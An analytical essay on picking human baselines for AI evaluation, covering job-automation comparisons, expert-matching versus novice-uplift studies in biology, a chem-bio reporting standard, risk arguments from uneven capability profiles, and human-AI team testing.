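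The best argument for comparing AI with a composite of specialists is that institutions do combine specialists. Hospitals, universities and law firms exist partly because no single person knows enough. A hospital patient with a heart problem and a skin problem sees a cardiologist and a dermatologist, and doesn't need one doctor to be excellent at both. For the patient, the composite expert exists, at least in rich countries and for people who can pay.

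Comparing AI with the relevant specialist works for decisions about a single question at a time. If a hospital has to decide who should read a skin scan, the dermatologist is the right comparison, and the dermatologist's knowledge of hearts is irrelevant. But an institution's performance also depends on how its specialists work together. They lose information when they hand over a case, and they may disagree about it or see the patient weeks apart. They also catch each other's mistakes, which can make the group better than its best member. A study comparing AI with a hospital should give the same cases to a working team and score the team's final answer.

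### Jobs and the practitioner with normal tools

For questions about jobs, the natural comparison group is practitioners working with their usual software, colleagues and AI assistants. An employer who buys an AI system to replace some of these practitioners' work needs the system to match the work they do under those conditions.

The Forecasting Institute's 90th-percentile professional is both too strong and too weak a standard for judging whether employers would replace workers with AI. Suppose a bookkeeper costs $30 an hour. A system that outperforms nine in ten bookkeepers could cost up to $150 for the same work and still meet the Institute's definition, but few employers would replace anyone at that price. A system that does the work about as well as a weak bookkeeper for $3 an hour would fail the definition, yet it could take over a good deal of bookkeeping. Employers care about the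 quality and price of the worker who would otherwise do the task, and that worker is more likely to be average than excellent.

A system that matches practitioners on a benchmark may still be far from replacing them, partly because a job consists of many tasks. If a system handles 18 of an accountant's 20 regular tasks and the other two need a person, the firm still needs accountants, though perhaps fewer. Under the Institute's threshold of 90 percent of tasks, this would count as a success for AI. How many jobs disappear depends on whether firms can combine the remaining tasks into fewer positions, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

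Benchmarks rarely test knowledge of a particular workplace. METR's contractors were much slower than the staff who maintained the code, which suggests that an AI could match a skilled newcomer and still fall far short of an experienced colleague. The newcomer is the better comparison for someone hiring a freelancer for a single project, and the colleague is the better one for someone considering layoffs.

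Legal, ethical and social obstacles can also stop a capable system from being used in a job. *Levels of AGI* gives this as a reason to define AGI by what a system could do and not by how much labour it has replaced. That makes sense for measuring capability, but it means that the paper's levels don't predict employment. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that their own score doesn't directly predict automation.

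### Matching a specialist and helping a novice

For dangerous capabilities, whether an AI system matches specialists and whether it helps novices are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A study of the first compares the system's score with specialists' scores, while a study of the second compares novices who have the system with novices who don't.

Suppose specialists succeed at a laboratory procedure 80 percent of the time and novices 5 percent. Model X scores 90 percent on a test of the procedure, but its advice assumes a lot of background, and novices who use it succeed 7 percent of the time. Model Y scores only 50 percent, but it explains the background, and novices who use it succeed 40 percent of the time. Y does far more to increase the number of people who can carry out the procedure, but a comparison with specialists would identify X as the dangerous model.

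*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 76 of them ordinary internet access and the other 77 the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

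The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so. Hong and colleagues chose the models because they had done well on biology benchmarks, but the models made no detectable difference to how many novices finished.

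The models may still have helped, since the trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit at success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. On cell culture alone, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

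Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps monitored. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a huge one seems unlikely, at least for the models and people studied.

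Hong and colleagues suggest that models that outscore experts help novices so little because expert-written benchmark questions don't test for what a novice lacks. A novice may not know what to ask, and may follow a wrong answer that an expert would spot. On the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some of the skills needed are physical or visual, such as keeping cells free of contamination and recognising healthy ones, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

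The participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and everyone had only four hours of training in using AI. But people who used the models more didn't do better on cell culture, so more use alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

"Novice" is as loose a label as "expert". Most participants in the study by Hong and colleagues were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They worked for hourly pay at set times and couldn't study the tasks at home. A determined attacker might work longer hours and have a colleague with laboratory training. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate of risk, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

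*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, covers benchmarks and treats studies of how much AI helps novices as a separate method. Its main human comparison is with specialists, whose performance people often treat as the threshold for concern. Developers must state the exact field of any experts and disclose differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

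The standard also warns that researchers who don't get the best performance from their human participants can overstate the risk. The low scores of the biologists who had to write code for ABC-Bench may be an example.

The standard requires a developer who reports no human baseline to explain why. The expected reason is that a baseline wasn't feasible, for example because of the law or the cost, or that it wouldn't have been informative, perhaps because older models already far outscored experts. The developer must then offer another point of comparison, such as a score that a panel of specialists has judged worrying. Comparing a new model only with the previous one can miss a growing danger, because each step can look small.

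One of the standard's invented examples uses both expert and novice comparisons. A developer commits in advance to raising its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Under this rule, a model could outscore experts on every benchmark and still not get the higher rating if it met too few of the other conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers only how clearly developers report their evidence, so a developer could follow it fully and still set the wrong thresholds.

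### From an uneven profile to a conclusion about risk

People draw conclusions about danger from uneven profiles in both directions. The alarming version of the argument, in which great skill in one field makes a system dangerous despite its gaps, needs four premises:

1. The system is ahead of people at a skill that some serious harm requires. **This premise depends on the comparison group.**
2. The system's test score carries over to the real activity.
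3. The system's weaknesses don't prevent the harm, because the harm doesn't require those abilities or because people or other tools fill the gaps.
4. Someone would use the system this way, or the system would act this way on its own, and safeguards wouldn't stop it.

The conclusion is that the system adds substantially to the risk. In the reassuring version, the premise about weaknesses is denied and the conclusion is that the system adds little to it.

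When the question is whether a system is dangerous, outperforming people matters only as a sign that it can do the harmful thing. It is a good sign only if the people in the comparison group can do that thing themselves. Beating the average adult at hacking therefore means little, while beating professional intruders under realistic conditions would be worrying. Replacing the professionals with average adults would make the peak in the system's profile look much higher without making the system any more dangerous.

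Using the same comparison group for X and Y always sharpens the contrast in a profile of the form "expert-level in X, below average in Y". This doesn't strengthen the argument about risk, because the system's abilities haven't changed.

The premise about weaknesses is harder to judge. Suppose a harmful plan has four independent steps, and a system working alone would succeed at them 95, 95, 90 and 10 percent of the time. Its chance of completing the plan is about 8 percent. If a person who succeeds 80 percent of the time takes over the last step, the chance rises to about 65 percent. The system's uneven profile is therefore fairly reassuring only if it has no capable partner.

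In Hong and colleagues' trial of such partnerships, the models supplied knowledge and the participants did the physical work, but only about one participant in 20 finished the central tasks. Novices using the models of mid-2025 found it much harder to fill the gaps in the models' abilities than a chart of strengths and weaknesses would suggest. A trained biologist might have filled them easily.

Reassuring claims about AI often assume that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* builds this assumption into its score, which lowers GPT-5's result from an average of 58 percent (one point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues report) to 24 percent. As support, the paper notes that the lower score is closer to GPT-5's 10 to 18 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated tests can be close by chance.

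The penalty for a weakness also depends on an arbitrary number. Some of the averages in the measure can't handle a zero, so the method replaces it with one in a million. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. Replacing the zero with one in a thousand would raise that to about 31 percent, although the model would still have no long-term memory. Nobody has shown which of these percentages better describes what the model can do.

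Hendrycks and colleagues accept that weak components limit a system's overall intelligence, but they don't conclude that systems short of AGI are safe. They list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and AI that can carry out complex cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A system with a low AGI score could still belong on that list.

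### People and AI as a team

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues think that comparing AI with unaided people is the wrong goal. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that today's tests reward systems that outperform people without human help, and so push developers towards replacing people. They want researchers to measure how well people and AI work together, which they expect to encourage systems that complement human abilities and produce better results for society.

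They argue partly from incentives. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, and a contest between a person and a machine doesn't reward asking a useful question or helping a colleague notice a mistake. They suggest starting with real software problems and four arrangements: a person alone, an AI system alone, the two working together live, and a person who hands over work and checks it later. They would keep tests of AI on its own, but as one kind of evidence among several.

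The biology trial supports part of their case. Only a trial with real people showed that high scores on biology benchmarks were a poor guide to what novices could do with the models. Tests of misuse also largely measure what an attacker and a chatbot can do together.

A study of people working with an AI system still needs a human baseline. Suppose people score 70 on their own, the AI system scores 85 on its own and the two together score 80. The team does 10 points better than people alone but 5 points worse than the AI system alone. A study that reports only the team's 80 can't show whether the AI system improves people's results or whether people improve the AI system's.

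The choice of people matters just as much when they work with AI. The same assistant might double a novice's output and slow an expert down, or do the reverse, so claiming that people work better with AI without specifying which people is as incomplete as claiming that AI beats people without doing so. Their skill with AI matters too, and it will probably change faster than their skill at the task.

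Team studies are also slow. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people, a laboratory and eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the trial ended. A benchmark can test a new model in days. Testing an AI system alone is also more relevant if it will act without supervision, because no person will be there to correct it.

Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that teams of people and AI deserve more attention than they get in questions about jobs and misuse, where people usually remain involved. The most useful studies would test people alone, AI alone and both together on the same tasks. Without testing AI alone, researchers could miss the point at which the person no longer adds anything.
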